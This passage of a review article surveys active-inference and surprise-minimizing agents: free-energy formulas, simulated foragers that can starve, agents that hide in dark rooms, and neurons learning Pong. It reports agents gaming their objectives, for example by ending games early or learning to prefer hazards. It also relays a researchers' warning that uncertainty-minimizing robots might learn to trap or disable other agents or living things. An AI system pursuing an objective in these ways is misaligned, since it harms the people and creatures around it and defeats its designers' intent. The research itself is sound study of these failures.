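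Subtracting the information gain from this quantity gives expected free energy, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information-gain term is "present by construction". The subtraction also takes the score below expected surprise, so a plan with a lower score can have higher expected surprise. In the choice between meals, the uncertain meal has a better score than the certain one (0 against 0.11) but a higher expected surprise (0.33 nats against 0.11).

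Their alternative is to score a plan by the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires, over both hidden states and observations. This keeps the information gain, and it reduces to ordinary free energy once an observation arrives, so the agent can perceive and plan with the same quantity. It gives the same scores as expected free energy in the dark-room example, but it does not penalize ambiguity. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, reports a more general result from follow-up work, which is that agents seek information for its own sake if they try to match a whole distribution, but not if they only try to make preferred outcomes likely.

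*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* uses physics to derive expected free energy for "precise" agents, whose observations and actions are completely determined by what happens in their environment. The paper argues that this is true of anything large enough for classical mechanics to apply, including people. The score then follows from the probabilities of the agent's paths, without an added term.

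As in the path version of the principle, though, the agent's "preferences" are only probabilities, here of what will happen to it given its history but not its next actions. According to the paper, any reinforcement-learning agent that meets its assumptions also behaves like an active-inference agent with some implicit preferences. That makes the formula a very general way of describing behaviour, but Thornton's dilemma applies to it again.

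Friston and colleagues also present expected free energy as a way of identifying a system's most likely path. Champion and colleagues found that this derivation applies to systems with almost no random fluctuations. Such systems have almost no ambiguity, so the ambiguity term is redundant. Friston and colleagues keep the term in applications so that the agent will seek out unambiguous situations, and this behavior is the reason for including it in agents with noisy sensors.

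Nuijten and colleagues instead keep variational free energy as the only quantity and change the model. They give the agent "epistemic priors" as well as preferences. These priors make a plan more probable in advance if it could lead to many different states, if those states produce clear observations, and if the agent would learn about its model from those observations. Minimizing the free energy of this enlarged model amounts to minimizing the expected free energy of the plans plus a penalty for changing beliefs.

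Nuijten and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In one, a T-shaped maze, the agent can visit a cue that reveals which arm holds the reward. The epistemic priors were enough to produce information-seeking, and the researchers also describe them as necessary for it. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the approach to agents that are learning several parts of their model, and adds a correction to stop free energy from rewarding randomness in the agent's actions.

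This shows that planning can be ordinary inference, which is useful for engineers. On the narrower question, though, it supports Millidge and colleagues, because the designer has moved the reward for information from the score into the model. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), a paper from within the tradition, describes the step in much the same way, saying that planning emerges when one gives paths with low expected free energy a higher prior probability. Kenny avoids the step. His single divergence differs from an expected free energy by an entropy term, but nobody in the field has used the version it comes closest to.

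The dispute has only a limited effect on self-preservation. If the dark-room agents minimize the free energy of the future instead, the one that prefers food scores staying at 2.28 and leaving at 0.98, so it still leaves. The one with preferences copied from the room scores staying at 0.06 and leaving at 2.77, so it still stays and starves. Only the agent with flat preferences behaves differently, because both plans now score 0.69 and it no longer has a reason to go out. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) builds an agent with flat preferences and a reward for novelty, so its behaviour depends entirely on the disputed part of the formula.

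### Four ways to specify the same goal

The preferences matter more, yet Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) remark in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have given "hardly any attention" to how to specify them or what difference the choice makes. The designer generally has to specify them in advance, since most active-inference agents cannot learn them.

Torresan and colleagues compared four designs on a three-by-three grid. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. It always knew which tile it was on, but had to learn where each action would take it. The designs combined two choices:

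- A *hard* goal puts nearly all the preference on one tile. A *soft* goal spreads it out, with more for tiles closer to the target.
- With *goal shaping*, the agent has a different preference for each time step, which marks out a route. Without it, the agent has the same preference at every step.

They trained ten agents of each design for 200 episodes of five steps. Of the 256 possible plans, six reach the goal.

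| | Hard goal | Soft goal |
|---|---|---|
| With goal shaping | Every agent succeeded from episode 8 onwards | Learned more slowly, with occasional failures even late in training |
| Without goal shaping | Learned slowly, with a drop in success around episode 50 | Similar, with a deeper drop but slightly more successes overall |

After the drop, at least 60 per cent of the agents without goal shaping succeeded in most episodes. Agents with a marked route did better, as expected. Failures among the others came from the risk term, which sometimes gave better scores to plans that missed the goal than to plans that reached it, especially if the agents had rarely tried the failing plans.

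Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an agent gives the goal tile a preference of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. If it knows that a plan will put it on a wrong tile at some step, the risk for that step is 4.61 nats. If it considers all nine tiles equally likely, the risk is only 1.91 nats. A familiar plan that reaches the goal on its fourth move passes through three wrong tiles first, for a total risk of 13.9 nats. A completely unfamiliar plan has a total risk of 7.6 nats over the same four moves, so it looks better.

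Goal shaping with a hard goal prevents this, because the right plan then matches the preferences at every step. Two other features of the design made the problem less severe for the other agents. The agents did not know which actions they had taken, so they also judged each plan by how well it explained what they had observed, which counted against unfamiliar plans. They also pooled the probabilities of all their plans before choosing an action, so they often made the right move even when a failing plan ranked highest.

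Torresan and colleagues point out that this flaw works as extra curiosity, since it makes agents try plans they know little about. In a grid with no hazards, the worst result is a failed episode. For an agent that can die, the same calculation could rank an unknown route above a familiar one that involves temporary hunger. A stronger preference for being fed would make the hungry steps count more against the familiar route.

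Marking out a route through goal shaping also had a drawback, because agents settled on one path and learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents without goal shaping eventually found all six paths. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a path, although they did not test this. They liken the designer's task to writing a reward function in reinforcement learning, where hard and soft goals correspond to sparse and frequent rewards. They conclude that goal-directed behaviour does not come from minimizing free energy alone.

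## Simulations of agents built to stay alive

In the dark-room calculation, a preference for being fed was enough to send the agent out for food. But that agent could always tell whether it was hungry, and it knew its chances of finding a meal. Several research groups have put active-inference agents into simulated bodies that can die, where the senses are unreliable or the agent has to learn how its world works. The designers made survival one of the agents' preferences, usually by having them prefer to be full. The agents still often died, and the experiments are most useful for showing why.

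### Correcting a deficit or anticipating it

The earliest work was mostly theoretical. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) distinguish homeostasis, which corrects a bodily deficit once it appears, from allostasis, which acts before it appears. Their main example is blood glucose. A meal raises glucose only minutes or hours later, so an animal that waited for a dangerous low would eat too late. They propose that the brain learns a model connecting eating now with glucose later, so it can treat "not eating" as an error to correct immediately. Their T-maze simulation reproduces patterns of dopamine release in an agent looking for a reward, but it does not put a body in danger. Simulations published in 2022 extended this work with separate generative models for corrective, anticipatory and goal-directed control of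 the body.

*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (Khan and Lowe, 2024) compares correction with anticipation in an agent that can starve. The agent's energy ranges from 0 to 1 and falls by 0.03 per step, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. It also needs company, but cannot die from lacking it. Food is present at random on 20 per cent of steps, and a meal adds 0.4 to the agent's energy. The agent can also explore, which guarantees food at the next step. It prefers not to feel its stomach rumble, which happens whenever its energy is below a set point of 0.7.

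In two of the four versions, a simulated stress hormone adjusts the set point. Its level depends on how surprising the agent's observations have become and how undecided the agent is between actions. The table gives the average share of a 300-step run that the agent survived, over ten runs of each version.

| | No learning | Learns how its actions change its state |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set point | 41% | 68% |
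| Set point adjusted by stress | 89% | 96% |

The basic agent spent 87 per cent of its actions on play and never explored, although exploring and then eating would have fed it within two steps. It felt the same stomach rumble at an energy of 0.69 as at 0.01. A set point of 0.7 gave it about 23 steps' warning before death. In the version without learning, the stress hormone raised the set point to 0.81 on average, which gave about 27 steps' warning.

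No version had a fixed, higher set point, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the stress signal from the benefit of an earlier warning. Khan and Lowe also discarded runs in which food or company appeared fewer than twice in the first 50 steps, which removed some of the harshest environments.

### Sensing the most urgent need

An agent with several needs can also die because it doesn't know which one is most urgent. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (August 2026) studied this problem with an earlier version of the grid forager that has to eat, drink and breathe. The grid has two food tiles and two water tiles. The agent's food and water levels start full and drop by one each step, and it dies if either reaches zero. Standing on water also uses up air, but in this version suffocation is not fatal.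 A fourth signal never changes and serves as a control. The agent survives a trial if it is alive after 60 steps.

The agent divides a fixed total precision among its noisy body signals, where precision is the probability that a reading is right. An agent that senses evenly has a precision of 0.65 on all four signals. An attentive agent gives 0.90 to the signal for whichever need it believes is most urgent and 0.567 to each of the others. Two readings in a row are wrong about one time in eight at a precision of 0.65, and one time in a hundred at 0.90. The study's scale runs from five down to zero, so an agent that starts full has only five steps to live and can't survive many wrong readings.

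The agent with even sensing survived 0.199 of its trials and the attentive agent 0.414, over 11 layouts with 32 runs of 100 trials on each. A third agent used the same uneven split but sensed its *least* urgent need most sharply. It did worse than the agent with even sensing, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.108 to 0.181, so uneven sensing alone does not explain the attentive agent's advantage.

On easy layouts, where hunger is the main danger, an agent that always sharpened its hunger signal did as well as the attentive agent, which constantly tracked its most urgent need. The attentive agent did better by 23.5 percentage points when food and water alternated as the more urgent need.

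Even so, the attentive agent died in most of its trials, as did the other two agents. All three had the same preference for being full on every need. Grimbly and colleagues also tested a planner with the true model of the environment, which survived only about 66% of the time. Some of the remaining deaths were probably unavoidable. On the layouts they class as "far", one resource is six cells from the start, and every agent scored zero. If a full agent has five steps to live, it cannot cover six cells, however well it senses its body.

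Other agents died because they planned too few steps ahead. All the agents planned three steps ahead, except in some tests with four-step plans. On one easy layout, which the researchers left out of the main figures, the agent with even sensing failed with three-step plans, whether it had to learn its model or was given the true one. With four-step plans, it survived when given the true model but still failed when it had to learn. The four-step tests used a single run of ten trials each, so they are only weak evidence of how the causes combine.

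According to the study's supplement, the researchers switched off the part of the plan score that rewarded information about hidden states, and scored plans only by how well the predicted sensations matched the preferences. The survival gain therefore came from preferences and sensing, and is not evidence for the disputed information term. The agents also chose plans partly at random, so they sometimes took a worse one.

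### When the planner never gets the signal

The attentive agent uses the sharpened signal to infer its present state, and its planner uses it to predict what the agent would sense under each plan. Grimbly and colleagues separated these uses by giving the planner an ordinary, evenly sensed model while the rest of the agent kept the sharpened one. Under the standard settings, this lowered survival by 20 percentage points, about half of the sharpened signal's benefit.

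The loss was far greater when the agent started with rigid priors. The agent learns what its body signals mean by counting how often each reading occurs with each level of need, and it begins with some imaginary counts. If it starts with a count of 0.1 for each of the six readings, a single real observation raises the probability of that reading from 0.17 to 0.69. If it starts with a count of 10 for each, the same observation raises the probability only to 0.18, so the agent hardly learns from experience.

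The table compares the main result with a test of rigid priors on three easy layouts, scored on trials 10 to 20 of each run.

| Agent | All 11 layouts, standard priors | Three easy layouts, rigid priors |
|---|---|---|
| Even sensing | 0.199 | 0.000 |
| Sharpens the most urgent need | 0.414 | 0.905 |
| Sharpens the least urgent need | 0.108 to 0.181 | 0.492 |
| Sharpens the most urgent need, but not for the planner | – | 0.023 |

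The two columns use different layouts, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In the second column, survival falls from 0.905 to 0.023 when the planner loses the sharpened signal, even though the agent's preferences and sensors stay the same. Under rigid priors, inference barely responds to new readings, and Grimbly and colleagues conclude that only the planner's use of the signal can then move the agent away from the actions its prior favours.

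The reverse test gave the sharpened signal to the planner but not to the inference step. On five easy layouts under standard priors, this agent survived 86.5% of its trials, compared with 69.6% for the full attentive agent. The sample was smaller and the intervals overlap, so this agent probably isn't better, but sharper inference was not essential in this setting.

A good model of the body did not guarantee survival either. After the same number of observations, the agent that sharpened its sensing of its least urgent need modeled its hunger signal more accurately than the agent with even sensing (0.52 against 0.30), but it died more often on the main set of layouts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gathering evidence for one's model amounts to keeping oneself alive. The attentive agent and the evenly sensing one both did best near the standard budget for total sensing and worse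 with much larger budgets. The researchers attribute the evenly sensing agent's decline to a planner that commits too firmly to one plan.

Finally, in one test of a changing environment, food tiles could turn to poison as the agent stepped onto them. At the lowest rate, 2 per cent per visit, the attentive agent survived 55.7 per cent of its trials and the evenly sensing agent 22.2 per cent. At 10 per cent per visit, survival fell to 8.4 per cent and 4.3 per cent. Eating often normally keeps an agent alive, but here it also meant risking poison often.

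### Sharper senses or stronger preferences

If an agent is in danger, a designer could sharpen its sense of the danger or make it prefer relief more strongly. In October, Grimbly and colleagues tested both on the agent that dies if any of its three needs goes unmet. Hunger and thirst have ten levels above zero and fall by one per step. Oxygen has six and falls by two per step under water, so the agent can die if it drinks for too long. It already knows where the food and water are and how its body changes, so it only has to learn what its body signals mean.

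The preference version ties the agent's preference for food to how hungry it believes it is, and does the same for water and thirst. It can't do this for oxygen, because there is no oxygen tile to seek. The table gives the average share of a 120-step episode that each version completed on 11 layouts.

| | Fixed preferences | Preferences grow with need |
|---|---|---|
| Even sensing | 0.56 | 0.67 |
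| Sharper sensing of the most urgent need | 0.83 | 0.94 |

This is a range of about 67 to 113 steps. These figures measure how long the agent lasted, whereas August's measured how often it reached the end, so the two sets are not comparable. The 95 per cent interval for the gain from sharper sensing alone is 0.12 to 0.44. For stronger preferences alone, it is −0.06 to 0.27, which includes no effect and a small loss.

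The researchers checked whether the preference version failed because it misestimated its hunger and thirst. They set its preferences from the true levels instead of its estimates, and survival did not change on any of the 11 layouts.

On these layouts, stronger preferences seemed to help where the baseline agent struggled (+0.36 on five layouts) and to hurt where it coped (−0.11 on the other six). This may be because strong preferences make an agent pursue one need single-mindedly, which is useful only when it would otherwise fail. But the researchers noticed this split after seeing the results, and they had chosen the layouts to bring out differences between ways of responding to urgency. They therefore fixed a new analysis in advance and ran it on 72 more layouts, which they ranked by difficulty using separate runs of the baseline agent.

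| Layouts | Effect of stronger preferences on share completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hardest | −0.008 | −0.025 to 0.016 |
| 24 middle | +0.059 | 0.003 to 0.122 |
| 24 easiest | +0.190 | 0.128 to 0.257 |
| All 72 | +0.080 | 0.046 to 0.118 |

The prediction failed. Stronger preferences had no measurable effect on the hardest layouts and helped most on the easiest. Across all 72 layouts, sharper sensing also helped (interval 0.076 to 0.147), though less than on the original layouts. Combining the two raised survival by more than the sum of their separate effects (interval for the extra gain 0.049 to 0.182). On the original layouts, the average combined effect had equaled that sum.

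The ranking runs suggest why stronger preferences did not help on the hardest layouts. On 51 of the 72 layouts, the baseline agent lasted ten steps (0.083 of the episode), which is exactly how long a full agent lasts if it never eats or never drinks. Because so many layouts tied, the researchers used travel distance, among other things, to decide which were hardest. The agent plans only three steps ahead, so if the food is further away than that, no plan it considers includes a meal. Strengthening its preference for food then barely changes how it ranks its plans. Grimbly and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they list longer planning among the next things to try.

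Stronger preferences also changed what the agent learned. The agent kept its most endangered need further from the lethal limit, so it experienced fewer levels of need. Its model was slightly better than the baseline's for the levels it visited, but worse on average over all levels. This becomes a problem if something forces the agent close to the limit, where it has little experience.

### Eating the last of the food

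Food never runs out in the October task, but in *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference* (Albarracin, Hipolito and colleagues, 2024), the food supply shrinks when the agent eats and regrows when it doesn't. Food and fullness each have three levels. The agent strongly prefers to be full, has no preference about how much food is left, and normally plans three steps ahead. Runs lasted only ten steps.

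| Variant | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Hardly ate and starved, or ate until the food was gone and starved | Alternated between eating and waiting, and survived whole runs after a learning phase |
| Wrong beliefs about what actions do, held with certainty | Ate at every step and starved | Sometimes stayed stuck, but could recover from less extreme errors |
| Also strongly prefers plentiful food | Stopped eating as food grew scarce, and usually died quickly | Survived longer |
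| Food regrows more slowly | Lasted about three steps | Survived whole runs |
| Plans one step ahead | Died almost at once | Learned to last longer, but not very long |

In the third row, a preference for plentiful food led the agent to starve itself to protect the food, so designers can't assume that a preference that seems prudent will keep an agent alive. The agent in the last row considers only its next state, so it has no reason to leave food for later, and learning could only partly make up for that.

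Most of these agents learned to survive, but they could carry what they learned from one run to the next, even when a run ended in death. Albarracin and colleagues report reliable survival only after the initial learning phase. The August agent also kept what it had learned across 100 trials on the same layout. Most animals and machines cannot learn from their own deaths, so for them the early trials matter most.

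### Comparison with reward-based agents

In *Sophisticated Learning*, Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023) found that their new algorithm had its clearest advantage over a reward-based agent in early trials. Their agents forage on a ten-by-ten grid where the resources move with the seasons. The new algorithm simulates possible futures as a branching tree and, within each branch, also simulates how its model would change after the observations made there. It can therefore seek information that would improve its model and, through it, its later plans. Its parent algorithm, sophisticated inference, searches the same kind of tree but updates only its beliefs about hidden states along the way.

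In early trials the new agent survived 8.2 per cent longer on average than its parent and 35 per cent longer than a Bayes-adaptive reinforcement-learning agent, which also accounts for its own uncertainty when planning but pursues rewards. The parent therefore survived about 25 per cent longer than the reward-based agent, so most of the new agent's advantage over that agent existed before the new kind of learning was added. The new agent and its parent eventually performed equally well, but the new agent reached that level 40 per cent faster.

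This is good evidence that the way an agent explores and plans affects how long it lives in an unfamiliar place, but it doesn't show that only active inference produces agents that try to survive. The reward-based agent also tried to survive, because its designers had rewarded it for getting what it needed. Hodson and colleagues say that active inference performs largely comparably to other algorithms on standard machine-learning tasks, and they cite earlier work in which it matches Bayesian reinforcement learning once the drive to explore is removed.

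Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, tested an agent on harder control problems with no risk of death, such as swinging a pendulum upright. The agent learns its whole model from scratch with neural networks. By its tenth episode, it kept the pendulum up for 75 per cent of the steps. It did better than the reward-based methods on three of the four tasks. Without the terms that reward information, the agent did not reach the goal in its tenth episode on three tasks, although random actions reached it.

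An agent that has never found its charger is in much the same position as the one that has never seen the pendulum upright. Its preference for a full battery can't guide it to the charger, so it needs another reason to explore. A pendulum can fall any number of times without harm, but a robot uses charge every minute it explores. The August and October studies both left out any reward for improving the agent's model of its body, and none of these experiments shows how much exploration is safe for an agent that can die.

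### Flat batteries and faulty gauges

Robots have kept themselves charged in the laboratory when their designers specified the limits. *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) describes a robot that has to maintain both its charge and its temperature. The charging station is under a blue lamp, far from a red lamp that provides warmth, so the robot has to leave one to use the other. Its control system, CogSis, works to keep both variables within set limits, and the robot carried out another task without running low on charge.

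A fault would test such a robot more severely, because it could make the robot's model wrong after the designer had got it right. Albarracin and colleagues simulated something similar by giving an agent incorrect tables for what its observations mean and what its actions do. Food was always available, so the agent only had to keep eating, but it ate erratically and its fullness rose and fell. A robot with a damaged gauge or a slipping wheel would have the same difficulty. It could recover only by learning that its old model no longer applied, and in the August study, agents with rigid priors learned too slowly and did badly.

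The CogSis researchers simulated the robot's charge and temperature sensors because they might have lost data on its behavior if a real battery had run out. If a robot had to learn from running out of charge, as the simulated foragers learn from dying, someone would need to recharge it after every mistake.

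## Experiments with agents that are given no survival preferences

The simulated foragers tried to stay alive because their designers had made them prefer being full. Other researchers have left such preferences out and built agents that only avoid surprise or that learn preferences from experience. Some of these agents kept out of danger, while others stood still in a quiet corner or learned to head straight for the hazard.

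### Playing Tetris to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Their reward was the negative of surprise:

r(s_t) = ln p(s_t)

Here s_t is the state of the game at step t, and p is a model fitted to the states the agent has already seen in the current episode. In Tetris, on a board four squares wide and ten high, the model records how often a block has occupied each square. If a square has been empty in 19 of 20 frames, the agent's penalty is 0.05 nats for finding it empty and 3.0 nats for finding it filled. The total penalty is the sum over all 40 squares.

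Each new state also changes the model. The agent therefore receives the model's current parameters and the step number as inputs, and can learn to accept some surprise now if that will make later states more familiar.

The agent received no score during training, but by the end it played Tetris almost perfectly and did not die. It did as well as an agent trained with a penalty for dying. New pieces keep arriving, so the board fills up unless the player clears rows, and a nearly empty board is the easiest one to keep returning to. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents trained to seek novelty instead piled up increasingly varied patterns of blocks in Tetris and made the humanoid jump off the cliff.

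In another test, enemies pursued the agent through a building with a safe room. The doors on the way to the room moved between episodes, so looking for them exposed the agent to more surprise. The agent did not find the room until it was also given a bonus for visiting new places. It then learned to accept more surprise early in the episode so that it would face much less later.

Berseth and colleagues attribute the successes to the instability of these worlds, where things go wrong even if the agent does nothing. They measured instability by estimating the entropy of the states an agent visits and comparing it with the entropy for an agent acting at random.

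| Game | Novelty-seeking agent, relative to random | Surprise-avoiding agent, relative to random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

A negative sum indicates an unstable world. In Tetris, random play produces about as much disorder as novelty-seeking, and producing less takes skill. In the Atari game Berzerk, random play is nearly as orderly as deliberate surprise-avoidance, so the agent learns little by avoiding surprise. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

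### When dying is the least surprising move

The agents also learned to keep surprise low by ending the game. An appendix to the paper reports that in Doom they learned to finish each episode as soon as possible, because the next one began in much the same state, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent could quickly stack its pieces in a single tower, which produces little entropy and ends the game. To discourage this, the researchers added "soft resets", in which losing cleared the board without ending the episode or erasing the model's record of everything so far.

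This appendix matters more than the scores for the question of self-preservation. The surprise-avoiding agent played Tetris well in a set-up where the game continued after a loss, and it dodged fireballs in one where they could not kill it. The reward formula helps explain why these conditions matter. In Tetris, the reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero, and each further step can only add to the total surprise. An agent that can end this accumulation by dying has a reason to do so unless dying is itself penalized. A soft reset prevents this by continuing the episode after a loss, but a robot that wrecks itself gets no such reset.

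The humanoid results are less open to this objection. Berseth and colleagues repeated those tests with episodes of fixed length, so that falling over could not end an episode early, and the agent still learned to fall less often on the cliff and on a narrow pedestal. Training was difficult on a third task, a moving treadmill.

### Hiding in the empty room

The agent from the earlier work, which was rewarded for unsurprising observations, often settled in a dark room when it had one. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested it in a small world with an empty room and a busy one. In the larger version, five particles moved about in the busy room, and the agent saw only a five-by-five patch of a fifteen-by-fifteen area. It could stop a particle permanently by tagging it, but it often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. It also tended to avoid the moving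 things in two three-dimensional worlds, one with monsters to shoot and one with a bouncing box to catch.

Rhinehart and colleagues tried to fix this by basing the agent's reward on its beliefs about the whole world, including the parts it could not see. In a simplified case, one particle jumps at random among ten squares, and the agent can either stay in the empty room or stand where it sees all ten. The table gives entropies in nats and leaves out the few steps the agent needs to reach the particle.

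| What the agent does | Entropy of what it sees | Its uncertainty about the particle at each step | Spread of the particle's believed positions over the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the empty room | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Watches the particle | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Tags the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes the entropy of its observations has no reason to leave the empty room. An agent that minimizes its uncertainty at each step will leave to look at the particle, but by that measure watching the particle is as good as tagging it to stop it. Only minimizing the last measure, as Rhinehart and colleagues set out to do, gives the agent a reason to stop the particle.

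The agents found and stopped the particles, shot the monsters and trapped the box without a task reward. An agent rewarded only for gaining information found the moving things but left them alone. In the monster game, it kept a nearby monster in the middle of its view, where there was always something new to learn. One variant came close to making its own dark room. It shot the monsters it could see, then turned back and forth to keep looking at the area it had just cleared.

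The formula does not fully exclude hiding. Rhinehart and colleagues penalized their main agent for divergence between its current beliefs and its average beliefs over the episode. In the simplified case, an agent that stays in the empty room is equally ignorant at every step, so the divergence is zero and it scores as well as an agent that has tagged the particle. The trained agents did not exploit this. The method also depends on the agent's model including the particles, because an agent that has never met them has nothing to be uncertain about. The researchers therefore trained a separate exploring agent to collect experience for the model.

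An objective that stops the agent from hiding creates a different danger. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with this objective would probably learn to trap or disable one another, since each is a source of uncertainty to the rest. A robot among living things might also learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperation would reduce its uncertainty more. They did not test either case, but both follow from the behaviour they considered a success with particles and monsters.

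### Choosing when to seek surprise

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that avoid surprise with agents that seek it. In a maze where nothing moved, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to stand still, while the surprise-seeking agent reached the goal. On a large map full of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-avoiding agent did better. It caught butterflies because each catch reduced the random movement around it, while the surprise-seeking agent left them alone.

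Because avoiding surprise and seeking it each fail in environments that suit the other, Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chooses between the two objectives before every episode. It learns which one moves the entropy of its states further, in either direction, from that of a random agent. If random behaviour gives an entropy of 10, avoiding surprise gives 9 and seeking it gives 16, the changes are 10 and 60 per cent, so the agent will mostly seek surprise, though it will still occasionally try avoiding it. They describe two earlier attempts to solve the problem by alternating between the objectives on a fixed schedule, one using two opposed players and the other a single agent with two sets of skills.

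The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris, where it regularly survived to the 200-step limit. But its rule measures influence over the world, which need not be useful or safe. On a small butterfly map, where the two objectives changed entropy by similar amounts, the agent settled on seeking surprise and avoided butterflies that even a random agent mostly caught. The rule would also favour a humanoid falling off a cliff over balancing on the edge if falling changed its entropy more.

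### Learning to prefer the hole

An agent can also start with no preferences and acquire them. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) tests this on a frozen lake of three by three squares, with a Frisbee in one of two places and a hole in the other. An active-inference agent with a strong built-in preference for the Frisbee over the hole scored 99.88 out of 100 on average. An agent without preferences reached the hole about as often as the Frisbee, because finding either reveals where the other is. An agent with only an aversion to the hole avoided both places until its time ran out.

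The researchers then let the agent learn what to prefer. For each time step in an episode, the agent counts the good, bad and neutral scores it has received at that step and treats their frequencies as its preferences. Each count starts at one. If every fall adds one to the bad count, five falls at the same step raise the agent's preference for a bad score at that step from a third to three quarters.

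Agents came to prefer whichever they happened to meet first, the hole or the Frisbee. The paper describes the hole-seeking agent as concluding that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". When the agent was also learning about the lake, it explored at first but reportedly went straight to the hole after five trials. That result is less certain, because another passage describes the preferences learned in this set-up as favouring the goal.

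This is the obstacle-loving behaviour that Junker and colleagues discuss, with a hazard in place of the obstacle. The paper argues that hole-seeking is not a failure, because an agent's ultimate goal is to keep a coherent phenotype and persist, and hole-seeking agents do both. They manage this in the simulation because each new episode puts them back at the start. Without restarts, the only hazards an agent could come to like are those that damage it without destroying it.

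A designer could guard against this with a rigid prior, such as a thousand imaginary counts for the Frisbee, but that would give the agent a preference.

### Changing a sign

Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, ran into the dark-room problem while trying to make an agent explore. Their agent stores its model of the world as a graph that people can inspect, and it strengthens the links that lead to correct predictions. Before giving it a task, they let it wander. During this phase its preference was its own average prediction, meaning what it expected to happen next, averaged over all the actions it might take. The expected free energy of an action a then becomes

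G(a) = KL[p(next state | a) ‖ p(next state)]

This is an information gain, the amount by which knowing the action changes the prediction. Information gain normally makes a plan better, but with this preference it makes a plan worse. An agent that minimized G would choose the actions that gave it the least information, and Pazem and colleagues recognized that it would stay wherever it could already predict everything.

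The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(ζG), where ζ is usually negative. They solved the problem by making ζ positive, so that the agent favours actions with a high information gain.

For example, the agent might be in a dark room with three actions, two that keep it there and one that takes it outside, and at first choose each equally often. Each action that keeps it in the room has a G of 0.41 nats, and leaving has a G of 1.10 nats. With ζ at −1, the probability of leaving falls from 0.33 to 0.20, and repeating the calculation with the new probabilities lowers it to 0.11. With ζ at +1, the first calculation raises the probability of leaving from 0.33 to 0.50.

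Pazem and colleagues derived the trap from the formula and did not run a wandering agent with a negative ζ. In a three-by-three grid where different squares could smell the same, wandering agents learned best with ζ at +1. By the end of training, these agents and the best task-driven agents could predict up to 69 steps in a row, compared with 60 for agents acting at random. With ζ at +3, the figure for wandering agents fell to 50, perhaps because they sought new information too strongly to revisit what they had learned.

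Agents that already had a target did worse when ζ was positive, managing only 28 steps at +3. The researchers suggest that these agents stayed in a region they could predict and did not learn the rest, which would make them a simulated case of the dark room. The same setting can therefore drive an agent out of the dark room or keep it there, depending on its preferences.

### Neurons that play Pong

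*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on living cells. The researchers grew human or mouse neurons on an array of electrodes, with about a million cells per array according to *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of the experiment. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball in a simulated game of Pong, and activity in two other areas moved the paddle up or down.

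When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes fired together in a regular burst lasting a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and then the ball set off in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, this feedback should be enough to teach them the game.

They compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen.

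| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Neurons that received no signals about the ball | 42 | No |
| An array with fluid but no cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise in a simulation | 38 | No |

Non-neuronal cells did not improve either. Random noise moved the paddle most but did not improve performance, so paddle movement alone does not explain the result. Human neurons started out worse than most of the controls but ended up better than all of them.

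Another 486 sessions varied the feedback. After a miss, some cultures received silence instead of unpredictable stimulation. For others, the ball bounced and carried on. Only the cultures that received unpredictable stimulation improved significantly during a session.

This is good evidence that the consequences of a miss shaped what the neurons did, but weaker evidence that they were responding to unpredictability in particular. The stimulation after a miss lasted forty times as long as the burst after a hit, so the neurons may have been learning to avoid a long interruption. No group received four seconds of regular stimulation after a miss, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

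The silent condition also fits the theory poorly. Cultures that received silence after a miss did somewhat better late in the session than cultures whose misses had no consequence. Silence is very predictable, so cells that sought predictable input might have learned to miss. The ball still restarted at random after the silence, so this was not a perfect dark room. But Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' own activity as a stand-in for surprise, and that entropy rose more after silence than after random stimulation. They caution that the entropy inside a culture need not match that of the signals it receives, which makes it harder to say what the cells were minimizing.

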